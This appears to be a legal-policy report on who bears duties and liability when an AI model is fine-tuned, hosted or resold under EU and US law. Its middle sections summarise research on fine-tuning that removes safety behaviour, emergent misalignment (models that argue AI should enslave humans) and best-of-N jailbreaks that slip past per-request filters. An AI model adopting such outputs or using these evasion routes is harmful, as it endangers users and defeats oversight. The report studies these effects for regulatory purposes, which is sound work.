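Lawyers disagree about how little use is enough to make a company a provider. Hacker and Holweg think a company becomes one as soon as its personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for a first screening, even if a person checks the result. CERRE considers the company's status less clear when staff rank the candidates themselves and use a chatbot only to summarise or compare their CVs. It warns that a low bar would turn a great many ordinary users into providers. CERRE's view is more convincing for summaries, but systematically comparing candidates is already close to ranking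 them.

Article 25 can't simply replace the one-third rule. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that general-purpose models have no intended purpose to depart from and no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.

EU lawmakers also agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. CERRE reported in June that guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation. Another 2026 amendment, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows limits on Article 25 for AI in certain regulated products where product law already gives equal protection.

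### American thresholds and the 15% proposal

California and New York have no special rule for fine-tuners. T would be a frontier developer only if it had itself used 10^26 operations, a thousand times what it actually used. That threshold is twice the European one for a company that fine-tunes L's model.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model that someone made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. T used 1/300 of that compute, so its version would instead have been a "covered model derivative". The bill would have required L, as the original developer, to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before licensing the weights, L would therefore have had to consider what customers like T might do with them. The European guidelines have no equally explicit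 rule.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) proposed a lower threshold in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They suggested adding fine-tuning compute to the total once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. The proposal was for a US executive order, since revoked, that imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations. They were concerned that a developer could train a model just below a legal threshold and then fine-tune it on so much general data that it was effectively continuing the original training.

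Pistillo and Villalobos derived the 15% from published data on how language models improve with scale. Researchers measure a model's general ability by its test loss, which is roughly how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In these data the loss varied by about 1% through chance, so they looked for a 2% improvement, large enough for them to be 95% sure it was real. Loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% improvement therefore takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144 times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

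By the same formula, adding a third to the compute, which is the European line, would lower the loss by about 4%, so a modifier could make a detectable improvement and still be well below the line. T's addition would lower the loss by about 0.01%, too little to detect.

| Rule | Compute T would need | T's 10^23 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, L's figure known | 5 × 10^25 | 1/500 |
| EU guidelines, L's figure unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1/33 |
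| California and New York | 10^26 | 1/1,000 |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25, and $10 million | 1/300 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 2.25 × 10^25 | 1/225 |

The proposal determines which compute counts towards a threshold, whereas the one-third rule determines who becomes responsible for the resulting model. The proposal also rests on data about original training, where the aim is general ability. A company that fine-tunes a model usually wants to change its behaviour, and test loss is a poor measure of that. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge one exception even for ability, in which a special training method greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

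### What a small amount of fine-tuning can do

Experiments have found that fine-tuning far below any of these thresholds can have large effects on safety. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 and tested them on 330 harmful requests. After training that cost less than $0.20 and used ten examples chosen to undo its safeguards, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests, up from 2%.

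Their result for harmless data is more relevant to a company like T. Training on a popular collection of ordinary instructions and answers raised GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers from about 6% to 32%, and Llama 2's from 0.3% to 16%. A fine-tuner with no bad intentions could therefore sell a much less safe model without noticing.

Later work found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for. On a set of eight questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for example by arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

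In one control experiment, the team trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This copy did not become misaligned. The two training runs used almost the same amount of compute, so no compute threshold could have distinguished them.

The fine-tuning also used very little compute. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, training a 400-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 7 × 10^18 operations. The European threshold for L's model is about seven million times higher.

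Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in small open-weight models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). With training data such as bad medical advice, up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model. Repair may therefore need little data, but a fine-tuner can attempt it only after testing its model and finding the problem.

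The percentages show that the amount of training poorly predicts its effect on safety. They are not estimates of how often commercial fine-tuning goes wrong, because all these models are much weaker than the best ones now on sale and the researchers often chose data to provoke a failure.

L could try to build safeguards that survive T's training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested one method by removing text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, to leave less dangerous knowledge to recover later. The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of it, over ten times better than earlier defences added after the main training. This is encouraging, but the original training used about 550 billion tokens. By the 6 × P × D formula, the attack used only about 0.05% of the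 original compute, far below the level where the EU rule begins. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

Neither L nor T can assume that L's safeguards still work in T's version, even if they are claimed to be durable. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two defences for open-weight models and found that small changes in the test could make a defence that had looked strong fail.

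### The case for a high threshold

The European Commission set the line where it did because it wanted a test that small companies could apply easily and that would not discourage them from building on existing models. A fixed number of operations would have been harsher on companies that modify large models, because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the compute used to train the original model corrects for this. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today and calls the rule mainly forward-looking, since companies are likely to use more compute for modifications in future.

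The number of modified models supports the Commission's approach. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama on one website at the end of 2024. Fine-tuning can cost less than 0.01% as much as the original training. If every fine-tuner had to carry out a full assessment of systemic risk, most would probably stop fine-tuning or ignore the law, and the regulator would have too many assessments to read.

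The Commission's argument about foresight is weaker. It justifies putting systemic-risk duties on companies that make large modifications by reasoning that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such big changes. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. But Pacchiardi and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's own research centre, knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and doubted that one would appear soon. The experiments with insecure code also suggest that such effects are hard to foresee, since L could hardly have guessed that training on insecure code would make its model hostile to humans.

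Hacker and Holweg consider a company that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech, using very little compute. The original provider may not know about the change. If the company uses the model in a chatbot, the rules for high-risk systems normally don't apply. Unless the company counts as a provider, nobody has to assess the new risk.

One proposal is to keep the one-third compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured look at what might go wrong because of the modification. A company would become a provider if its modification crossed the threshold or if the scan raised concerns. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally raise none, but fine-tuning a model for a police force might, even with a small dataset, because it could affect people's legal rights. The scan would also cover changes that use no training compute, such as connecting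 a model to a nuclear regulator's files.

This fits the evidence better than compute alone, but a scan of the data and the intended use would have found nothing alarming in the experiments with harmless data. The company would also be judging for itself whether it had created a major risk, and Hacker and Holweg themselves expect firms to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers.

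Testing the modified model would catch more. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or their answers to the same questions one by one. They leave policymakers to decide how large a difference should count, and accept that a proxy such as compute may be necessary where full testing costs too much. A comparison limited to safety would not be expensive for T, however, because T could put the same few hundred harmful requests to L's model and its own, following the method Qi, Zeng and colleagues used. T would then know whether there was a problem, without taking on the full duties of a provider.

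Endal and colleagues, who advise companies or work in them, describe two approaches companies can take in the meantime. A cautious company documents every modification as if the duties applied. A more pragmatic one documents only modifications that pass the compute threshold or clearly change the model's behaviour or risks, and accepts that it may have to defend that judgement later. They recommend a risk assessment in either case, but a company that fears becoming a provider has some reason not to assess the risks thoroughly.

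### Who reports an incident

Suppose someone uses T's version of the model, hosted by H, to carry out an attack that shuts down a hospital. H has the attacker's requests and T knows what it changed, but neither has to report the attack under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which place that duty on providers of models with systemic risk. T is not such a provider because its fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold, and H does not become one merely by hosting the model.

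L may still have to report the incident. The European Commission's definition of a serious incident covers any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that leads "directly or indirectly" to certain grave harms, including deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If T has not legally created a new model, its version is arguably still L's model, and L must report. L would reply that T's training caused the failure and that the Commission says different considerations apply when another company modifies a model. The argument that L must report is more convincing, because otherwise nobody would have to tell the regulator.

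But L may not find out. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to make it easier for modifiers, other businesses and users to report incidents to them or to the authorities. Signatories' own reporting deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. The Code does not oblige T or H to tell L anything unless they have signed it.

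Theft raises the same difficulty. The Commission treats a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, as something a provider must report. A thief who copied T's weights would get nearly everything that L had used 1.5 × 10^26 operations to create. If T didn't tell L about the theft, L could not report it.

Above the one-third line, T would have to report incidents with its own version. L might also have to report them if its original model had contributed. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping an unmodified copy of the base model so that investigators can run the same requests through both. If only T's version produces the harmful answer, T's changes are the likely cause. The comparison is less helpful when the original also fails sometimes, or when the harm required both L's capabilities and T's training.

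Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider under Article 25 will have to report. A business that has turned T's model into a recruiting tool will therefore have to report, even though it may understand the model less well than anyone else in the chain.

T is not a frontier developer, so it has no reporting duty in California or New York either. T's version is probably a frontier model, because most of its training took place in L's run, which used more than 10^26 operations. But California's duty covers incidents involving a developer's own frontier models, and L could argue that this one now belongs to T. L could avoid much of the uncertainty by writing a reporting duty into T's licence and requiring T to put the same duty in its contract with H.

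## What can a model host control, and what must it do?

A host that runs a model can monitor its users and refuse their requests, but one that only stores weights can at most know who downloaded a copy. The duties the law can sensibly impose on a host therefore depend on which of four businesses it is in.

A cloud company may resell a closed model, whose weights the developer does not publish, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does with Anthropic's Claude. A service such as Fireworks AI runs open weights for its customers. A repository such as Hugging Face stores weights for download. A fine-tuning service usually also runs the customer's finished model on its own servers.

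| Host | Who sees prompts and outputs | Who can cut off a user | Who holds the weights | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud reselling a closed model | The cloud, the developer or both | Whoever runs the service | The cloud, the developer or both | The cloud can stop selling it; the developer can end the contract |
| Service running open weights | The service | The service | The service and everyone with a copy | The service, for its own customers |
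| Repository | Only whoever runs a downloaded copy | Nobody, once the user has a copy | The repository and everyone with a copy | The repository can delete only its own copy |
| Fine-tuning service | The service | The service | Usually the service | The service, or the customer by deleting it |

In the example, H resells a closed model supplied by T. Because T did not train the original model, L is one step further from the users than Anthropic is from AWS's customers.

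### Who watches a closed model on someone else's cloud

Until June 2026, model developers saw none of the traffic on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to their models. InfoQ (2026) reports that guaranteeing this had helped Bedrock pass customers' legal and security reviews. AWS runs the models in accounts that their developers can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Claude's developer, Anthropic, therefore couldn't watch for abuse of the model on Bedrock, though AWS could.

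Anthropic changed the terms when it released Claude Fable 5 that month, requiring every cloud selling the model to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. A filter that examines each request separately may miss the pattern.

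At first, Bedrock customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let their data leave AWS's systems. Under the current terms, in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days and its staff may review it, but Anthropic does not receive it. Bedrock does not run the model for customers who have not agreed to this. Anthropic thus requires the traffic to be monitored, and AWS monitors it.

Other clouds divide the work differently. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for Fable and several OpenAI models, and both Google and the developers run automated checks on the logs. Customers who want Fable 5 must agree to share this data with Anthropic. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud, so Anthropic may be examining the logs there.

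Which company monitors a customer for abuse can depend on the model the customer buys from Microsoft's catalogue. According to Microsoft's data privacy terms, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, checks for abuse and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. Microsoft also sells Claude, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic operates that service, even when it runs on Microsoft's hardware, and reviews the content that its safety systems flag.

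Cloud providers can also cut off customers' access. Microsoft emails a customer once it has confirmed abuse, usually allows time to explain or fix the problem, and may then suspend or end access. Google can suspend a customer's access to its other cloud services as well as to the model. AWS can suspend customers who break its terms or the model developer's, or who don't answer its questions, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

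A ban on one cloud does not close the customer's accounts on the others, and monitoring has the same weakness. Suppose an attacker sends 300 versions of a request, 100 through each of three clouds. If the clouds don't share their logs, each sees only a third of the attack. The developer is the obvious company to combine the logs, but under AWS's current terms it doesn't receive the prompts.

Developers may not need the prompts themselves. When Claude runs on Microsoft's hardware, the prompts that Anthropic retains stay on that hardware, but Anthropic keeps safety scores and account identifiers on its own systems. If every cloud sent the developer similar records, the developer could notice a suspicious customer on several clouds without reading anyone's prompts. It would still need a way to tell that accounts on different clouds belonged to the same customer.

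### Customers who don't want monitoring

Many business customers objected to the 30-day rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that banks, hospitals and law firms could not use the models with confidential data, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use. In September 2026, after talking to more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud accounts the customers control. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring without retaining prompts.

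Until Anthropic's system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable without any data retention. AWS's terms for Fable 5 and 5.1 end this exception on 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company's real-time filters still apply to these customers. The exception prevents only the search for patterns over time, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping the data.

The new system also lets customers decide who reviews flagged activity. This should work when someone has stolen a customer's login, which Anthropic said it had seen happen, because the customer will want to catch the thief. It is a poor safeguard if the customer is misusing the model.

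Google's terms for its ordinary models have a similar gap. Google staff may log and review suspicious prompts, but customers who have signed a separate master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

All these arrangements are contractual, so developers and clouds can loosen them when customers complain, as Anthropic did within three months. L could require T to make H keep logs, but T and H might later persuade L to drop the requirement.

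### When a third party runs open weights

A developer that publishes its weights has much less say. Bedrock offers both closed and open-weight models from OpenAI. AWS keeps flagged traffic on the closed models for up to 30 days, but its terms exempt the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, along with two related safety models.

AWS's responsible AI policy also covers other companies' models, so AWS can ban a customer who uses one of OpenAI's open models, such as gpt-oss, for fraud. But the extra retention for OpenAI's closed models does not apply to the open ones. A strict requirement would achieve little, since a customer who disliked it could take the same weights to another host or run them on its own computers.

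A company that hosts open weights also competes with other hosts selling the same model. If it keeps logs and bans suspicious users, some customers will prefer a host that doesn't. It also may not know what to look for. A developer that has tested its model for dangerous knowledge knows which questions are worrying, but unless it publishes or shares those results, the host has to write its filters without them.

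A legal duty on every service that runs a powerful open model would remove the advantage hosts gain by being lax. The duty would not cover people who run the model privately, but large models need expensive hardware, and many users would rather rent access than buy that hardware.

### Services that fine-tune for customers

A fine-tuning service sees the training data, the finished model and often the prompts, so it is well placed to notice when training has weakened the model's safeguards.

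When a customer fine-tunes a model that Microsoft runs, Microsoft tests the new version for harmful responses but records only whether it is fit to deploy. Keeping such a limited record protects customers' secrets, but if a model that passed later caused harm, an investigator could not tell from the record how narrowly it had passed. The fine-tuned model is available only to the customer who paid for it, who can also delete it.

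The tests would probably catch much of the damage that Qi, Zeng and colleagues found, because those researchers also measured answers to harmful requests. The tests might miss the kind of change that Betley and colleagues produced, in which a model trained on insecure code gave hostile answers to innocent questions.

AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes lighter monitoring for customised versions of Amazon's Nova models. AWS checks use fully automatically, and none of its staff review prompts or outputs.

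### Repositories under the EU AI Act

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a general-purpose model and uploads it to another company's repository is the model's provider. The developer places the model on the market when it first uploads it for download in the EU. So Hugging Face doesn't have a provider's duties for models that others store there.

This is sensible, because a repository's operator knows little about how a stranger trained a model. But the guidelines cover only the simple example. If T uploads its version of L's model, L may be responsible for a file that it did not upload and can't delete, because T is not the provider of a new model. The guidelines don't cover someone who uploads stolen weights either.

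Developers who publish their model's weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk, so L wouldn't qualify for them by publishing its model openly.

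### When the developer excludes the EU

When a developer outside the EU supplies its model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds the model into a product it sells in the EU, the Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use of the model in the EU, including in other companies' products, the company that built the product becomes the provider instead.

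Suppose L and T are American, and L's licence bans any use in the EU. A small American business builds a chatbot on H's service and sells it in France. The business would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to evaluate the model and secure the weights, but it can't do either because H holds the weights and the business sees only outputs. Its only safe course is to stay out of France or choose another model.

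The business might not know about the ban, which is in a private contract between L and T. The guidelines don't specify whether a ban counts if the company that inherits the duties could not have read it. It should not count, because counting it would be unfair to that company and L could easily publish the restriction.

A partial ban is probably not enough. Meta's terms for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family withheld rights from companies based in the EU but let Europeans use products that contained the models. That permission would make it hard for Meta to argue that it had clearly excluded the EU.

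The rule also covers only companies that build the model into a system. If L had banned the model from the EU and H sold Europeans direct access to it without building it into a system, H would not fit the Commission's description of the company that takes L's place.

### What the Digital Services Act protects

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a host (a company that stores information for its users) is not liable for illegal content that a user has stored if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly to remove it or block access once it does. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store. The AI Act leaves these liability rules in place.

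Hosts must give people a way to report illegal content. Under Article 16, a report gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination. This is easy when someone uploads a model named after an actress with sample images of her undressed. It is much harder when someone reports that a language model gives good advice on making nerve gas, because the host would have to run the model and find an expert to judge the answers.

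Even then, the model may be legal. The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity, and a dangerous model does not necessarily meet that definition. A regulator could plausibly argue that a model is illegal content if its provider never ran the tests that the AI Act requires, but a repository could hardly be expected to reach that conclusion from an anonymous complaint.

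A repository that merely accepts uploads has a stronger claim to the protection than a service that runs models. H does more than store T's file, because its computers produce a new answer to every request. It also chose the model and sells it for profit. EU courts have refused the protection to companies whose active role gives them knowledge or control of the content, and H's position looks close to that.

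Article 18 may matter more for incidents. It requires a hosting service to tell the police if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If H counts as a hosting service, perhaps because it stores users' prompts, it would have to report signs of a planned attack on a hospital, even though the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models don't require it to.

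### How repositories moderate models

Hugging Face relies at least partly on reports to moderate models. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Hugging Face's policy as allowing staff to ask the uploader for changes, lower a model's ranking, mark it as unsuitable for some audiences or remove it.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) analysed the descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a repository that specialises in image generation. They found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fake images of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Making such a model could take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

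Many of the models were clearly meant for making sexual images, which both sites' rules prohibited without the consent of the person depicted. The study counted only models that were still available, so it doesn't show what share of such models the sites had removed. These should be among the easiest harmful models to find, because uploaders name the person to attract downloads, whereas someone who uploads a language model without its safeguards doesn't have to advertise what it can do.

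Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. A duty on one repository therefore has little effect if another accepts the same files.

### American proposals for customer checks

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. The proposal would also have required the companies and their foreign resellers to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to the National Law Review.

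The proposal had not become law when the policy database AGORA collected its copy in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. By then, the president had revoked one of the two executive orders the proposal was based on.

The proposal covered customers who rent computing power to run their own software. A foreign T that rented servers for its fine-tuning would have had to identify itself. H's customers probably would not, because they only send requests to a model that H has chosen. The proposal did not cover American customers.

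A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

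Data centres will therefore have to find out who owns their large customers, and ownership tests in other fields have often worked badly. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the aim is to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip exports. The check is not meant to catch misuse in general, such as by a criminal in the United States who rents a single server.

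### NIST's draft guidance

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers hosts more directly. It recommends that cloud companies protect weights with security that matches the risk of misuse. Repositories are advised to write terms of service that reduce misuse, monitor for evidence of misuse, and report what they find. It also recommends that app stores and similar platforms add their own safeguards to models that people can use directly on the platform.

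The draft also asks developers to monitor the platforms that distribute their models, and to request that those platforms do their own monitoring and share how they do it. For open weights, it suggests that developers set up a way to receive reports of misuse and work with repositories to counter versions designed to cause harm. These measures are more realistic than expecting L to track every copy, but a host can refuse L's request.

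NIST published this second draft in January 2025. A 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the draft as still active in August 2025. Even a final version would be voluntary.

### The burden on open research

Critics of host duties worry most about small research groups. A repository that had to assess every model before publishing it might accept uploads only from large companies that could supply the paperwork. If it faced large fines for missing a problem, it would have good reason to delete any model that attracted a complaint.

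Some researchers need to share unsafe models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues published the small misaligned models they had made so that others could study how misalignment arises. A rule against hosting misaligned models would remove these research models along with the dangerous ones.

The burden on a host would depend on the duty. Pistillo and Villalobos counted 80,000 modified versions of Llama. If an automatic test of each one needed ten minutes of a person's attention, testing them all would take about seven years of one person's work, which a large repository could afford. If each version needed a week of expert study, the work would take one expert about 1,600 years.

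Repositories already run automatic checks for malicious code at this scale. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned more than 4 million versions of models on Hugging Face and flagged problems in about 51,700 models. A repository can therefore check uploads without shutting out small groups. A scan for dangerous knowledge might still not work, because dangerous knowledge is harder to recognise than malicious code.

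Under a lighter duty, repositories would have to respond to well-supported reports and look more closely at only the most capable models. Risky but useful research models could stay available to people who gave their names and a reason for wanting them. NIST's draft similarly suggests that developers could give approved researchers access to models with fewer safeguards and promise not to sue those who test models in good faith.

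Requiring names would still slow some researchers down, especially those without a university post, and one approved person could leak a copy. Slowing researchers down is hard to justify for a 500-million-parameter model built to study misalignment, but a short delay seems reasonable for a model like L's, because nobody can recall the weights once they have been shared.

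## Who pays for harm, and can contracts shift the burden?

A person harmed by an AI model can often sue several companies in its supply chain, including companies that had no legal duty to test it. Contracts between those companies can determine which of them ultimately pays, but they can't take away the victim's right to sue or release a company from its duties to a regulator.

### The EU's new product liability rules

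The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes companies pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it.

The directive counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals have a right to compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A company that loses money because a model deleted its records has to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

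Suppose a business sells a health-advice chatbot in France, built on H's service. Because of T's training, the model can recommend a dangerous dose of a common drug. A user follows this advice and suffers injuries valued at €3 million.

The business is a manufacturer because it sells the chatbot under its own name. It is also liable for defects in the components it chose to build in, so it can't avoid liability by proving that the defect was in T's model.

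T is liable as the maker of a defective component. The directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control. This test has no compute threshold. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also makes the product more dangerous. So T could have to pay for harm from its version even though it has none of a provider's duties under the European Commission's one-third test.

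A company that modifies a product has a defence if the defect lies in a part it did not change. This defence would suit a garage that replaces a car's brakes. It helps T little, because fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the model, and T would struggle to identify a part it had not changed.

L's liability is less clear. L's original model refused to recommend dangerous doses, and a company is normally not liable for a defect that arose after it put its product on the market. But this defence does not cover a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and under the directive, control includes authorising or consenting to a modification. L's licence allowed T to fine-tune the model, so on a literal reading, L consented to T's changes and loses the defence.

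L would still have the component maker's defence if it could prove that the fault came from the design of the finished product. No court has yet decided how these provisions apply to a model licence. If courts adopt the literal reading, developers that license weights for fine-tuning will have a strong reason to check how their customers use those weights.

H's liability depends on how it sells the model. The directive counts a digital service as a component if the product can't work without it, so H would be liable for a defect in its own service, such as a safety filter that failed. If H sells the model under its own brand, it is a manufacturer. If L and T are American and H is the first to put the model on the European market, H may be an importer, and importers are liable for defects in foreign products.

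Owning L does not by itself make P liable under the directive, but P would be liable if it had put its own name on the model.

The user can claim the full €3 million from any one of the liable companies, which can then seek contributions from the others under national law. The user can still claim the full amount if an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm. A manufacturer can agree by contract not to seek a contribution from a small software supplier, but the directive includes partner and linked companies when it measures the supplier's size, so a tiny laboratory that belonged to P would not qualify.

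Defects in a model are hard to prove, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company refuses. It also presumes one if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. That second presumption helps less against T, because the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require T to test its version. If the technology is too complex for a claimant to prove the case fully, the court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company then has to disprove it.

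The directive exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity, such as a hobbyist's model. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells is still liable for that product.

### Negligence and component parts in the United States

In the United States, most claims of this kind rest on state law. A claimant who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, did not take reasonable care and so caused the harm.

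Who pays depends largely on what the defendant could foresee. L would say that it could not have predicted the effects of T's training, and Wang and colleagues note that the builders of a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that, under the law, a company need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. On this view, a company can't excuse itself by saying that its AI agent behaved unpredictably, because AI agents are widely known to be unpredictable.

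Their argument concerns companies that deploy agents and draws heavily on Australian and English cases, but it still fits T well. In published experiments, harmless training data has weakened a model's safeguards, so T can hardly call that effect unforeseeable. The business that sells the chatbot can't blame the software either. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian decision that rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

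Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), argues that applying it to AI could discourage systems that do far more good than harm. His concern applies most strongly to a company like L, whose model may end up in thousands of products it has never seen.

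American courts limit that exposure through the component-parts doctrine. The supplier of a part is liable if the part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it played a substantial role in integrating the part into the finished product and that integration made the product defective. A supplier that only sold a sound part is not liable if the buyer uses it badly.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

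A Florida lawsuit tested whether the doctrine could make Google liable for a chatbot that another company sold. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on the language model LaMDA at Google. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. That November they left and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In May 2023, Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.

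Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, started using the app in April 2023 and became deeply attached to one of its characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, that October.

Two months before the suit, Google had agreed to a $2.7 billion deal in which it licensed Character Technologies' model and rehired the founders and several other key employees, without buying the company. Garcia alleged that the deal left only a shell behind. But the deal came just over five months after Sewell's death and could not have contributed to it, so her main claims against Google depended on what it had done earlier.

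This account comes mostly from Garcia's complaint, as summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the May 2025 order in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims proceed. At that stage, a court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim.

The court accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker. Garcia alleged that the founders first built the app's model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the product could not have existed without Google's chips. If Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public, that would not have been enough. The court also contrasted Google's role with that of a company that designed seats with a carmaker. An earlier court had not considered that joint design work substantial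 participation.

Garcia could also sue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The court inferred knowledge from allegations that Google's staff had studied the dangers of its models. It considered the help substantial because Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies. In an earlier case, the Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided terrorists who used the same service as everybody else.

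Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider evidence of what had changed since 2021. If Google believed that it or Character Technologies had dealt with the early concerns, the finding on knowledge might not have held up. Google told Law360, in *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it had not created or managed any part of the app.

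The negligence ruling is less convincing as applied to Google. The court found that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had released the app and could control the risk. But it discussed them as a group, and Character Technologies, not Google, released the app.

The court treated the app as a product for product liability claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. It dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Garcia had already dropped Alphabet from the case, so the court did not decide whether a parent company could be liable.

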